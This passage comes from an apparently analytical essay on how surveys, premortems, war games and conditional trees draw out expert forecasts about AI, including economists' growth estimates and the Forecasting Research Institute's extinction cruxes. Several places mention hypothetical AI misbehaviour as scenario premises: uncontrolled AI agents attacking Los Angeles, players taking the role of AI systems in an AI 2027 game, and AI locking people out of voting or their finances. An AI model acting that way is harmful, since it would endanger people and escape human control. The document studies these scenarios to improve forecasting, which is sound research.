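The invented pair fits Cunningham's account because they disagree more about whether rapid progress will come than about what it would do. Among the economists, however, disagreement about its effects is more than fifty times as large as disagreement about whether it will come. The pattern is the same for the other groups and economic measures. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a summary that attributes 5.2% of the variance to disagreement about AI capabilities,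 but nearly all of that share comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen.

However, the last row of the table depends on the very answers whose meaning is in doubt. By the formula that Karger and colleagues use, the variance due to disagreement about arrival is

D² × Var(p)

where D is the gap between average expected growth in the rapid scenario and in the other two, and Var(p) is the variance of the economists' probabilities for the rapid scenario. Working backwards from the published figures for 2030, D is about one percentage point. If it were about seven points and nothing else changed, disagreement about arrival would be as large as disagreement about effects. In practice, a larger D would probably come with more disagreement about effects too. But if economists quietly pictured a weaker AI than the scenario describes, D is too small, and the result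 understates how much the disagreement over AI progress matters.

Three other features of the calculation matter less or have an uncertain effect. First, it treats the slow and moderate scenarios as one, although economists disagreed widely about how likely the slow one was. A quarter of them gave it less than 17%, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. Their growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 points in 2030, so by a rough estimate the omitted disagreement accounts for less than 2% of the variance.

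The researchers also dropped economists whose answers implied an impossible negative variance for the slow and moderate scenarios. They put the share dropped at 11% to 21%, depending on the question, though a table in their appendix gives 6% to 16%. Economists who give the rapid scenario a high probability and expect it to have large effects are the most likely to be dropped, so the exclusion may make the scenarios look less important.

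Finally, two people can accept the rapid scenario and still imagine different AI systems. One may picture AI that fits the rapid scenario only slightly better than the moderate one, while the other pictures AI that goes far beyond the rapid scenario. Their disagreement about capabilities then appears in the table as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect is small.

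Cunningham's claim may also hold for the people he compared. Published forecasts come from people who each chose their own assumptions about AI, including some at the extremes. Karger and colleagues note that their sample may not include the people in industry with the most extreme expectations. Their result is good evidence that academic economists would still disagree after accepting the same written scenario, but weaker evidence about what divides those economists from people who expect AI to cause explosive growth.

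### Three explanations for 3.5%

The economists' mild forecast could be their considered view of what capable AI would do. It could also come from staying too close to the historical data they were looking at, or from picturing a weaker AI.

Their written explanations mostly support the first of these. Economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption to explain why powerful AI would bring only modest growth. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Many also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. "Power plants and robots need to be built first," one wrote about growth up to 2030.

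Their adoption forecasts fit this account. In the rapid-progress scenario, the median economist expected generative AI to assist with 24% of US work hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050. Someone who accepts that the scenario's AI exists but expects most firms to use it sparingly for years is still answering the question.

But slow adoption explains the 2030 forecasts better than the 2050 ones. Use of AI more than doubles between those dates, yet forecast growth rises only from 3.3% to 3.5%. An economist could explain this by arguing that the gains are temporary, or that sectors AI can't speed up will hold back the rest. Or she may have assumed that AI stops improving after 2030, because the scenario specifies its abilities only for that year.

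Some economists lowered their growth forecasts because they took the premise seriously and thought AI could severely disrupt society. One wrote that AI might escape human control and destroy most of civilisation, "thus reducing GDP growth to 0". Karger and colleagues report that others mentioned war, social collapse or large numbers of people leaving work.

The researchers suggest that respondents may have relied too heavily on historical data, which the survey displayed prominently. Superforecasters cited historical growth trends more than any other consideration, and a number of economists doubted double-digit growth because no developed economy has sustained it. Past growth is weaker evidence about a future in which machines outdo people at most tasks. The historical data may have lowered everyone's forecasts, but it did not determine them, since AI experts took the same survey and still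 forecast 5.3%.

Silent substitution is the hardest explanation to rule out. The trolley experiments showed that people often answer from their own beliefs even when a question states an outcome as certain. Karger and colleagues looked for signs of this in the written explanations and found that respondents who departed from the scenarios mostly assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. They take this consistency as a sign that differing interpretations explain little of the disagreement. That is reasonable, but if many respondents assumed slower progress in robotics, their forecasts could all be too low.

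One forecaster listed "brittle deployment in complex domains" among the things that might hold back growth under rapid progress, although the scenario counts only abilities that AI performs as reliably as people do. The forecaster may have meant the firms installing the AI, not the AI itself. Economists also gave much the same ranking of which occupations would grow by 2030 whether or not they assumed rapid progress. Slow adoption could explain that too, and each person ranked only ten of 43 occupations, so the comparison would detect only large changes. But they forecast that blue-collar work would make up 8% of the labour force in 2050 under rapid progress, compared with 11% unconditionally, which suggests that they took the scenario's robots into account.

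If people were discounting their answers because they doubted the scenario, those who found it less likely should have forecast less growth. A second survey gives some evidence against this. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute polls regularly, answered a shorter version in February 2026:

| Group | Median chance of rapid scenario | Growth if rapid, 2030 | Growth if rapid, 2050 |
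|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, main survey | 10% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Economists, LEAP | 20% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Computer scientists, LEAP | 15% | 5.0% | 5.5% |

Compared with the economists in the main survey, LEAP's economists thought the scenario twice as likely but forecast slightly less growth for 2030 and slightly more for 2050. LEAP's computer scientists thought the scenario less likely than its economists did but forecast much more growth. Doubt about the premise therefore does not explain the differences between groups well. It could still have lowered some individuals' answers, and even someone who does not doubt the premise may picture a weaker AI than the text describes.

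Overall, a considered view is the best explanation for the economists' 2030 forecasts. Their 2050 forecasts are harder to interpret, because the most common explanation, slow adoption, should matter less by then. Researchers could test the alternatives by changing the survey for randomly chosen groups:

- Hide the historical data from half of the respondents. If their forecasts under rapid progress are much higher, the data was holding the others back.
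- Ask half of them for the rapid forecast before the unconditional one. A difference would show that the first number affects the second.
- After the forecast, check what respondents pictured, as an interviewer would, and invite a revision. Large revisions would reveal silent substitution.
- Add to the scenario that firms already use AI for 90% of the tasks it can do. An economist who blamed slow adoption should now raise her forecast. If she keeps it at 3.5%, she must have another reason, and the researchers can ask for it.

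Splitting the 69 economists in half would put about 35 in each group, enough to detect only large effects. These changes would be easier to try first on the much larger public sample.

### How other surveys word the premise

A similar set of three scenarios, used in an earlier LEAP survey, had drawn criticism before Karger and colleagues published their results. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected that even the slow scenario assumes a great deal of progress. Bouchard argued that the survey gave no option to someone who expected AI to stagnate until 2031, and that offering only these three might lead people to treat "slow" as the least progress possible. Bouchard put the chance of AI gaining the slow scenario's abilities by the end of 2030 at well under 1 in 1,000. A respondent who shared this view would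 reject the premise of all three scenarios.

Connacher Murphy, who worked on LEAP's report, replied to Bouchard that the question was which scenario would match reality best. If progress fell short of the slow scenario, the slow scenario would still be the best match, and Murphy thought the panel could understand this. More scenarios would also have made the survey longer, and other questions covered a wider range of outcomes. Some respondents even thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Murphy agreed that the report should include the "best matching" qualification with the results.

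This reply works for the question LEAP asked, about which scenario would come closest, but it doesn't solve the problem for a conditional forecast. If "slow" includes stagnation, a forecaster has to decide whether to imagine the AI in the description or the much weaker AI she expects. "Rapid" is ambiguous in the same way, because it covers both AI that falls somewhat short of the description and AI that far exceeds it. A respondent who pictures weaker AI than the text describes may simply have followed the instructions. Progress in AI software since 2025 has made parts of the slow scenario look modest, but that doesn't show how the wording affected people who answered at the time.

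LEAP's question had another problem, which titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, describes in detail. It asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030, but the report presented the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. Suppose, using titotal's figures, that someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The share she should predict is

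0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

The institute corrected the wording of its report but defended the question, arguing that researchers can check in 2030 how the panel voted, whereas people may still disagree about which scenario came true. titotal recommends asking for the expert's own probability first and adding a separate question about the panel. That would suit sceptics, who may expect their colleagues to be more easily impressed than they are themselves.

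Older surveys show how much the description of the AI can affect experts' answers. The AI Impacts project surveyed machine-learning researchers several times and, like Müller and Bostrom, asked them to assume that human-level AI would eventually exist and then judge its consequences. In its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, it asked some when machines would outperform people at every task and others when machines could fully automate every occupation. The median date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

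Those dates are now mainly of historical interest, but the 69-year gap is still a reason for caution. Murphy notes that people can reasonably dispute whether automating all tasks amounts to automating all occupations. But few would expect that difference to account for 69 years. If similar descriptions lead people to imagine such different machines, asking them to "assume that human-level AI exists" does not give them all the same premise.

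The format in which people give a probability can matter even more. Bouchard cites a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. Murphy regards this as a difficulty in measuring very small probabilities, separate from the wording of scenarios. But a sceptic who thinks catastrophe unlikely even with AGI has to give a very small probability.

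A survey can also put the assumption in a question about dates, such as "When will AI outperform professionals in every desk job, assuming this happens this century?"

Asking experts to assume that such AI will arrive this century lets sceptics answer, but it leaves their doubt out of the result. Someone who sees only a 10% chance of arrival this century can give 2050 as her median date under that assumption, which implies a 5% chance of arrival by then. Someone certain that it will arrive this century can give the same date, and for him it implies a 50% chance. Readers need to know how likely each expert thought arrival was before they conclude from a median of 2050 that experts expect such AI by then.

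### Writing a scenario that sceptics can answer

These surveys suggest several rules for writing scenarios. A set of scenarios should begin with one in which AI barely improves, so that nobody has to choose a future they consider absurd. The probability question can ask which scenario will fit best, but the conditional question should tell respondents to take the description literally and specify whether AI has only the listed abilities or at least those abilities.

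A survey should put cognitive work and robotics in separate conditions, since respondents in the main survey tended to separate them anyway. A question about 2050 should also stipulate what happens to AI after 2030. If the question doesn't specify how widely AI is adopted, it should ask respondents to forecast that too, so that a reader can see how much of a mild answer depends on adoption.

Experts should explain each conditional forecast separately. If they give one explanation for all the scenarios, readers may not be able to tell which reasons apply to the rapid scenario. Experts also need a way to decline to give a forecast and say why.

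A question along these lines might read:

"You don't need to think the following is likely. By the end of 2030, AI can do all 100 office tasks listed below as cheaply and reliably as an experienced worker. Robots are no better than they are today, and neither AI nor robots improve after 2030. What share of US work hours will involve this AI in 2035 and in 2045? What will average annual GDP growth be in 2045–2049? What will do most to limit that growth? If you can't answer, which part of the description is the obstacle?"

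A second version could let the robots improve, and a third could let AI keep improving after 2030. An economist who gives 3.5% in all three would have to explain why neither change affects growth.

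## Exercises that treat the condition as having already happened

A sceptic who reads that AI surpasses people by 2030 can keep asking herself whether it will. A facilitator can try to prevent this by telling her that it already has. She then has to explain how it happened or decide what to do next, and neither task requires her to say how likely it was. Business teams, defence analysts and AI researchers all run such exercises. They produce plenty of reasons and plans, but people who imagine an event tend to find it more likely afterwards, which matters if the goal is to elicit probabilities.

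### Explaining an event in advance

Psychologists call the basic technique prospective hindsight. In 1989, Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington compared people who explained an event that had definitely occurred with people who explained one that might occur. Collins's *The premortem* reports that treating the event as certain produced about 30% more reasons. Certainty mattered more than the past tense, and people who treated the event as certain gave more reasons that described particular actions and incidents. The prompt "AGI will definitely arrive in 2030. How did it happen?" should therefore work about as well as a story set in 2031.

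Mitchell and colleagues counted the reasons without judging their quality. The psychologist Gary Klein later wrote that the technique improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons" by 30%, but Collins points out that the experiment does not support the word "correctly".

In *Creativity in Strategic Planning*, Rollier and Turner (1992) asked 64 experienced business people to write plans for two small technology companies. For one company, the planners read scenarios about the future. For the other, they imagined that the scenarios had taken place the year before and reconstructed the strategy that had led to success. They wrote an average of 15.0 planning statements when looking back and 13.5 when looking forward. Two retired planning executives rated the plans on 18 questions about quality, and the two approaches did not differ significantly on any of them.

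Many planners did not follow the instruction to look back. Although the scenarios were in the past tense, 20 of the 64 planners never used it in their own statements. The half who used it most wrote more proactive plans when looking back than when looking forward (3.78 against 3.16 on a five-point scale), while the other half scored slightly lower when looking back. Rollier and Turner grouped planners by the tense they used, so more motivated planners may have both used the past tense more and written more proactive plans. Still, verb tense is an easy way to check for signs that someone has accepted a premise. An economist who has been told that AGI arrived last year and writes that firms "would probably" adopt it slowly may still be treating its arrival as a possibility.

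### From premortems to the "Day After"

Klein built the premortem on prospective hindsight. After a team hears its project plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Each member privately writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally keep quiet out of politeness. The members take turns reading out one reason at a time until the list is complete, and the project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan. Doubters have permission to speak because the announcement makes finding fault the task.

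Collins describes two tests of the premortem. In 2010, Veinott and colleagues had 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown during a flu outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered their confidence in it about twice as much as listing its pros and cons did. In 2016, Gallop and Bischoff gave 101 programme managers and engineers a plan for adding a new fuse to a torpedo, based on a real case. Compared with teams that brainstormed, teams that held a premortem found more risks that experts rated as both creative and plausible, and more of the serious risks that the people in the real case had missed. *Premortem light* reports that a shorter premortem led to better plans and fewer errors in team challenges.

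People may also explain an imagined failure in ways that flatter themselves. Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, ran four studies with 2,345 participants who predicted basketball and fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failing were less confident than those who imagined succeeding, but they put more blame on factors outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. An economist explaining why her mild forecast for AI proved wrong might likewise blame a freak breakthrough and not revise her theory of growth.

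RAND's "Day After" exercises add decisions to the explanation. Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993), in *"The Day After..." Study*, ran the first series for the US Air Force, with 239 officials, military staff, analysts and journalists. Groups of six to 12 advised an imaginary president in three steps:

1. On "the day of", they faced a critical change, such as the loss of central control over the Soviet nuclear arsenal.
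2. On "the day after", someone had used nuclear weapons, and they had to respond.
3. On "the day before", they went back months or years and looked for policies that would have made the crisis less likely or less harmful.

Each step ended with a memo to the president. Millot and colleagues had considered a questionnaire but rejected it, partly because the answers would depend too much on wording and because percentages would suggest more precision than they could claim. They wanted to know which schools of thought would dominate the debate in Washington.

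Their results show that people can accept a dramatic premise and still respond mildly. In the scenarios about the Soviet arsenal and a nuclear war in South Asia, most participants did not doubt that the weapons had gone off, but they leaned against American intervention because they did not think vital US interests were immediately at risk.

The "day before" step also resembles backcasting, in which participants imagine being in a future they want and describe how the world got there. RAND (2025) describes a June 2024 workshop that combined backcasting with historical examples to think about AI. An expert who regards talk of AI doom as hype might find a hopeful future easier to reason from, though her answers would be less informative about risk.

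### When players fight the scenario

In a war game, players make decisions in an unfolding conflict and umpires determine the results. Players "fight the scenario" when they dispute the set-up instead. For example, an officer told that an enemy division crossed a river overnight may object that no bridge there could carry its tanks.

Umpires have several standard ways to handle a player who objects to the scenario. They can ask everyone to accept it before play begins, or note the objection and promise to discuss it afterwards. They can add a detail that explains the disputed event, such as a temporary bridge that enemy engineers built in the dark. If the player is right and the error matters, they can change the scenario.

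The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* covers games for education and training as well as for planning and executive decisions. In training, an officer can practise giving orders without believing the scenario, so telling her to play along does little harm. The instruction is riskier when the game is meant to gather her judgment, because she may stop objecting but keep reasoning from a situation she finds more believable. For example, an AI sceptic told to "just assume" the premise may spend the game giving advice for an ordinary software failure.

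Supplying a reason works better, although it narrows the condition, like any added detail. The objections are still worth keeping because they show why the player gives A a low probability.

### What AI exercises stipulate and record

RAND has adapted the "Day After" format to AGI. Rich Girven, who works on the exercises, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now reports hundreds of simulations.

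*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which 10 to 16 people spend two hours playing the committee of senior officials that advises the US president on national security. They need no preparation. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months ahead, and the players assume that technology and politics have otherwise hardly changed. The exercise therefore stipulates AGI or an AI crisis, as opposed to having players reason as if they had learned that it had happened. An expert briefs the players, a facilitator leads the discussion, and the situation then changes, usually for the worse.

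Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, and Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, report on two others in the series:

| Scenario | Runs | What players are told | What their advice depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China launches a $200 billion programme to reach AGI in 12 months. A US company then says it has reached AGI and asks for government support. | Whether the technical claims are true, and whether the first to reach AGI gains a lasting advantage |
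| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, investigators trace it to uncontrolled AI agents. | Who was responsible, and whether more attacks would follow |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | An AI-generated virus escapes and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. | Whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes their nature |

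The players are mostly current and former officials and policy analysts. RAND invited some officials because they had worked on AI and others because AGI might affect their agencies. About 50 people took part in the four runs of Robot Insurgency and 119 in the ten runs of Viral Uplift.

Notetakers record the issues the players' decisions depend on, the capabilities they wish they had and the response plans they think the government needs. The procedure Smith and colleagues describe has no step for collecting probabilities. That suits RAND's purpose, which Girven describes as preparedness, not prediction. Sarma and colleagues add that plans for demanding scenarios are often useful in easier ones.

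In Two Moonshots, players learn only that a company claims to have built AGI, so a sceptic can take part without accepting the claim and recommend only that it be checked. Predd and colleagues found that recommendations varied with how each player defined AGI and how much time they thought remained. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a large advantage favoured more aggressive action. A mild recommendation could therefore come from doubting the company or from expecting AGI to change little, and the facilitator would have to ask the player which reason applied.

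In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, players could blame China or terrorists, and they favoured very different responses depending on the culprit. The second turn confirms that AI agents are acting on their own, so players can no longer assume a more familiar enemy. But by then the scenario has also stipulated much of the harm, so the players' advice cannot show how likely they think AI is to cause such harm.

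Two other games cover a longer period. Researchers with links to Cambridge developed Intelligence Rising, in which players run governments and technology companies that compete to build transformative AI. Its facilitators had overseen 43 games by 2024 and wrote up the strategies that kept recurring. The AI Futures Project's tabletop game grew out of *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research. Some players represent companies and governments, and others play the AI systems themselves. Both games are for exploring how a race might unfold. The organisers choose the starting assumptions, so the frequency of disasters across games is not an estimate of P(B|A).

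These exercises can also be used to collect numbers. RAND's guide to a tabletop exercise on military command also has experts look back from an imagined future and evaluate risks during the exercise. An AI exercise could ask players for conditional forecasts in the same way, provided they give their own views and not those of the officials they are playing.

### Why imagined events seem more likely

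In a study published in 1978, the psychologist John Carroll had people imagine the result of the 1976 US presidential election before it took place. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than those who imagined Gerald Ford winning, although they had learned nothing new about the election. Carroll found a similar effect, again without new information, when people imagined how a college football team would fare.

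Derek Koehler reviewed this research in 1991 and concluded that any task in which people treat a hypothesis as true is enough to raise their confidence in it. While they assume it, they interpret evidence to fit it and look for more evidence that supports it, and they continue to do so after the task ends. Accepting a condition for the sake of argument is such a task. The drop in confidence after a premortem may be partly the same effect, since a person who has just imagined failure finds failure more likely. That drop is useful in an overconfident team, but it doesn't show that the new estimate is accurate.

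The effect can also reverse when imagining is difficult. People who easily think of three ways to fail an exam expect to do worse, but those who struggle to think of twelve may conclude that failure is unlikely. A facilitator who asks a sceptic for a dozen routes to AGI could therefore make her more sceptical.

Working through detailed scenarios can distort even experts' probability judgments. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock had specialists do this for the futures of Canada and Japan. As they broke broad possibilities into specific stories, they gave the stories probabilities that added up to more than one, although only one of the futures could happen. "Foxes", experts who draw on many ideas and accept complexity, were more prone to this than "hedgehogs", who explain events through one big idea. CXO Advisory's summary of the book calls such confusion the danger of open-mindedness.

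Foxes normally forecast better than hedgehogs. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports that when events surprised them, foxes changed their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that Bayes' rule required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. But the same openness seems to make foxes change their beliefs too much in response to a good story. In an AI exercise, the sceptics most willing to imagine that the premise is true may therefore end up with the least reliable estimates of P(A).

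Rescaling probabilities to add up to 100% does not remove the distortion that vivid scenarios can cause. Suppose an expert gives slow, moderate and rapid AI progress probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%. After working through a vivid story about each, she gives 50%, 50% and 25%, which adds up to 125%. Dividing by 1.25 gives 40%, 40% and 20%, but the probability of rapid progress has still doubled, although she has seen no new evidence.

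The effect also makes it hard to interpret what participants say afterwards. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, draws on a full-day exercise held with Canada's Privy Council Office in spring 2025. It urges governments to prepare for the most challenging scenarios, partly because they are increasingly plausible. Progress in AI is a good reason to think so, but spending a day imagining the scenarios would also push people towards that conclusion.

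### Getting a usable forecast from an exercise

Anyone who wants P(A) should collect it before the exercise, or from people who never take part. Suppose a sceptic gives AGI by 2030 a 2% chance, plays a game in which it arrives, and then gives it 10%. If she puts the risk of catastrophe given AGI by 2030 at 30%, her overall risk of catastrophe from AGI by that date is 0.6% using the first figure and 3% using the second. She should write down the first figure before playing, because people who know how something turned out tend to misremember how likely they thought it was, and a vivid game might have a similar effect.

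The exercise is suited to eliciting P(B|A), but the story should stop once A has happened. If a facilitator announces that AGI arrived and caused a catastrophe, then asks why, the exercise will produce a useful list of mechanisms but will also make catastrophe seem more likely. Players can instead spend a turn dealing with AGI, describe what they are picturing and privately give P(B|A). The facilitator should reveal a catastrophe and ask players to explain it only after they have given their estimates.

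Comparing that forecast with one from before the game could help explain a sceptic's mild answer. Suppose she put the risk of catastrophe given AGI at 2% before the game, and at 20% after a turn in which AI systems began to misbehave. She may have accepted the premise, or the story may have frightened her. To separate the two, the organisers could randomly give half of a group of sceptics a version in which the first months go smoothly. If forecasts rise even in that version, which should lower them, the earlier answers were probably too low because the sceptics had never really pictured AGI. If they rise only in the alarming version, the story is the more likely cause.

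Nobody has shown that playing through a condition makes conditional forecasts more accurate, not just more vivid. Gallop and Bischoff's torpedo study comes closest, because their teams identified risks that had occurred in a real project, but finding a risk is different from judging its probability. A direct test would randomly assign forecasters to read a scenario or play through it, using conditions that might come true within months, such as an AI company withdrawing a new model soon after release. Where the condition came true, researchers could compare both groups' forecasts with what followed. The readers would need as much time as the players, since a two-hour game might help only by making people think about the question for two hours.

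## Conditional trees and chains of conditional probabilities

An interviewer can let each expert choose the premise by asking what could happen in the next few years that would change their mind about the long run, and by how much. Experts are unlikely to dismiss an event as absurd if they chose it themselves. In a crisis exercise, by contrast, all players get the same premise, whether or not they find it believable.

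The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in a project that ran from May 2022 to October 2023, described in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). The long-run outcome was human extinction from AI, defined as AI causing the world's population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. A crux is a nearer-term question whose answer would change someone's forecast of that outcome. A conditional tree is a diagram of cruxes leading to the outcome, with a conditional probability at each branch.

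### Letting experts choose the condition

The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. An interview had four main steps:

1. The expert gave a probability of extinction from AI by 2100 and named the main forces that might raise or lower it.
2. The expert brainstormed events that could happen by a first date, usually 2030, and would raise that probability a lot. Each event had to be at least 10% likely in the expert's own judgment.
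3. The expert chose the best event, or combined several, and gave a new probability of extinction supposing that it happened.
4. The interviewer repeated the exercise for later dates, usually 2050 and 2070, building on the earlier events.

A question-writing team that included the interviewers then turned the chosen events into 75 forecasting questions, though it never finished wording some of them. One expert had described a "warning shot" in which AI locks many people out of control over some important part of their lives. The team's version would come true if any of five things happened by 2030. One is AI systems stopping at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election, and another is AI systems cutting off at least 1% of a country's people from their financial assets for a year.

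The 10% rule is the main protection against premise rejection. A sceptic who gives AGI by 2030 a 2% chance could instead choose a condition she finds believable, such as AI systems doing most of the purchasing at a large company. But her choice ensures only that she accepts the condition, and other people have to forecast from it later.

The study is also a weak test of the method on sceptics. Of the 21 experts, 13 put the risk of extinction above 10% and only one put it below 1%. The researchers added the three superforecasters partly to balance the group, since all three had given estimates below 10%.

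Even so, some interviews went badly. The default dates did not suit people who expected advanced AI soon, because the important events might happen long before 2050. The interviewers began letting people choose their own dates, but by then they had lost useful material. Some interviewees, mostly older professors, would not follow the format, and the team found their answers hard or impossible to turn into questions. Interviewees also tended to propose dramatic, improbable events instead of more likely but duller ones, and McCaslin and colleagues suspect that their technique encouraged this. They regret not asking during the interview how likely each event was, which would have shown immediately whether it met the 10% rule.

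The interview guide also warns of a mistake almost the reverse of premise rejection. When asked for an all-things-considered probability of extinction, people sometimes say it is very high if nobody acts to prevent it. That is a conditional forecast, so the interviewer has to ask again for the unconditional one.

### How the researchers scored a crux

The researchers then quickly screened the 75 questions. Eight superforecasters, who each put the risk of extinction below 1%, spent about a minute on each question. Five colleagues familiar with the concerned experts' views picked the questions they thought those experts would find most informative. The researchers kept 11 questions and later restored two more. The same superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. Eleven concerned experts also took part, but each rated only a few questions, so each question had four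 to six experts. On average, the superforecasters put the probability of extinction at 0.25%, and the experts put it at 16.8%.

McCaslin and colleagues write U for the ultimate outcome and c for the crux, which correspond to B and A in the earlier notation. They measured a crux by its value of information (VOI), which is how much learning its answer is expected to change one person's forecast of U:

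VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c) ‖ P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c) ‖ P(U))

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a new probability p is from an old one q:

KL(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The formula averages how much the forecast changes after a "yes" and after a "no", weighted by how likely each answer is. The result is zero when neither answer moves the forecast. The forecaster supplies P(U), P(c) and P(U|c), and P(U|not c) follows from the law of total probability.

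Someone who is already almost sure that extinction won't happen has little left to learn, so her VOI is small for any crux. To compare people fairly, the researchers divided VOI by the entropy of U, which measures her present uncertainty:

H(U) = −P(U) log P(U) − (1 − P(U)) log(1 − P(U))

This is also the most she could learn, because it is the VOI of being told whether U will happen. The result is the share of her uncertainty that she expects the crux to remove.

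Coherent answers also have a ceiling. Since c and U cannot both happen more often than U does,

P(U|c) ≤ P(U) / P(c)

Suppose a forecaster puts extinction at 1%, and at 10% if the crux comes true. The ceiling allows this only if the crux is no more than 10% likely. Within that limit, her score depends heavily on how likely she thinks the crux is:

| P(c) | Share of maximum VOI |
|---|---|
| 10% | 42% |
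| 5% | 15% |
| 1% | 2.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% |

Her view of the consequences is the same in every row, so the score falls only because she doubts the condition more. Even if she were certain of extinction if the crux came true, the score would be only 8% at P(c) = 0.1% and 0.8% at 0.01%.

This is sensible for deciding which events to watch, since few people would spend much effort watching for something that almost certainly won't happen. But it doesn't help us find out what sceptics think would follow from events they don't expect. A list of cruxes ranked by VOI will tend to leave those events out, so anyone using one to study disagreement also needs to see P(c) and P(U|c).

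An improbable condition can score highly if the outcome is even less probable. One superforecaster gave the "warning shot" described above a 0.5% chance, but said that it would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. That crux scored 25% of the maximum, because half of this person's total risk came from cases in which the event happened (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%). The other seven thought the event much more likely, at 18% on average, but barely changed their forecasts when they assumed it would happen. Three did not change them at all, and one lowered the risk.

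The forecaster who most doubted the condition gave the most dramatic answer about its consequences, which is good evidence that at least one sceptic could reason from a premise without believing it. The others' mild answers are harder to interpret, partly because a forecaster's other probabilities limit how high the conditional one can be. Someone who puts extinction at 0.25% and the warning shot at 18% cannot coherently put extinction above 1.4% if the warning shot happens.

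The survey checked whether answers were coherent and asked people to revise those that weren't. McCaslin and colleagues report that forecasters often struggled at first, giving conditional forecasts that implied more risk through the crux alone than their overall forecasts allowed. Suppose a sceptic says that extinction is 0.1% likely, that a crux is 20% likely, and that extinction would be 5% likely given the crux. The last two figures imply at least a 1% risk. She can raise her overall forecast to 1%, cut the crux to 2%, or cut her conditional forecast to 0.5%. The last option lowers her conditional forecast tenfold to preserve an overall forecast that may have been the least considered of the three.

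Researchers should therefore keep the original answers as well as the corrected ones, since a mismatch can be informative, as Molly argues.

### What the trees showed

To see whether the interviews were worthwhile, the researchers compared the 13 tree questions with ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, such as whether a language model would beat a top grandmaster at chess and whether AI would generate a full-length film. Nine of the 13 scored higher with the superforecasters than any of the ten platform questions.

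Among questions resolving by 2030, the tree questions were on average nine times as informative as the comparison questions (p = .025, so a gap this large would be unlikely if the two kinds were equally informative). Among questions resolving later, they were 11 times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

The comparison favoured the trees because people on forecasting platforms mostly write and answer questions that interest them, without trying to maximise VOI. The tree questions had also passed a screening by the same superforecasters who later scored them, while the researchers chose the platform questions mainly for popularity.

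That screening may have helped little with the near-term questions, because people's scores were unstable. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between the one-minute and 20-minute ratings was only 0.03. In the first round, all the superforecasters gave zero value to a question about whether revenue from deep learning would double every two years, but two months later it ranked second. The person who scored the warning shot question at 25% of the maximum had scored it at 1.8% in the first round, when the wording was the same.

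Without that one rating, the warning shot's average score falls from 3.55% to about 0.5%, and by a rough calculation the headline ninefold advantage falls to about sixfold. The trees still do better, but the ranking of individual questions means little because no difference between two particular questions was statistically significant. McCaslin and colleagues present the scores mainly as a demonstration of the method.

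The ratings are more useful for showing how people can imagine different worlds from the same words. The concerned experts' most informative question was whether there would be no aligned AGI by 2070, meaning no highly capable system that reliably pursues what people want. On average, they said a "yes" would raise the risk of extinction by half, while the superforecasters said it would lower the risk by a fifth.

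The two groups may have had different worlds in mind. The question resolves "yes" if AGI exists but nobody has aligned it, and also if nobody has built AGI. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters thought the second case more likely. The condition allows either case, but an analyst could easily take the superforecasters' answer to mean that unaligned AGI is harmless. Asking about each case separately would show what they think of each.

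The warning shot again raises the problem of learning and intervening, because it would be evidence that AI is dangerous but might cause people to make AI safer. The experts said that it would nearly double the risk of extinction. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked why, since an alarming event might frighten governments into acting. The institute replied that very few experts had rated the question, and that those experts might expect little reaction to people losing access to voting or bank accounts. In a related project, concerned participants expected more destructive warning shots to lower the risk, mostly because of the response they would provoke.

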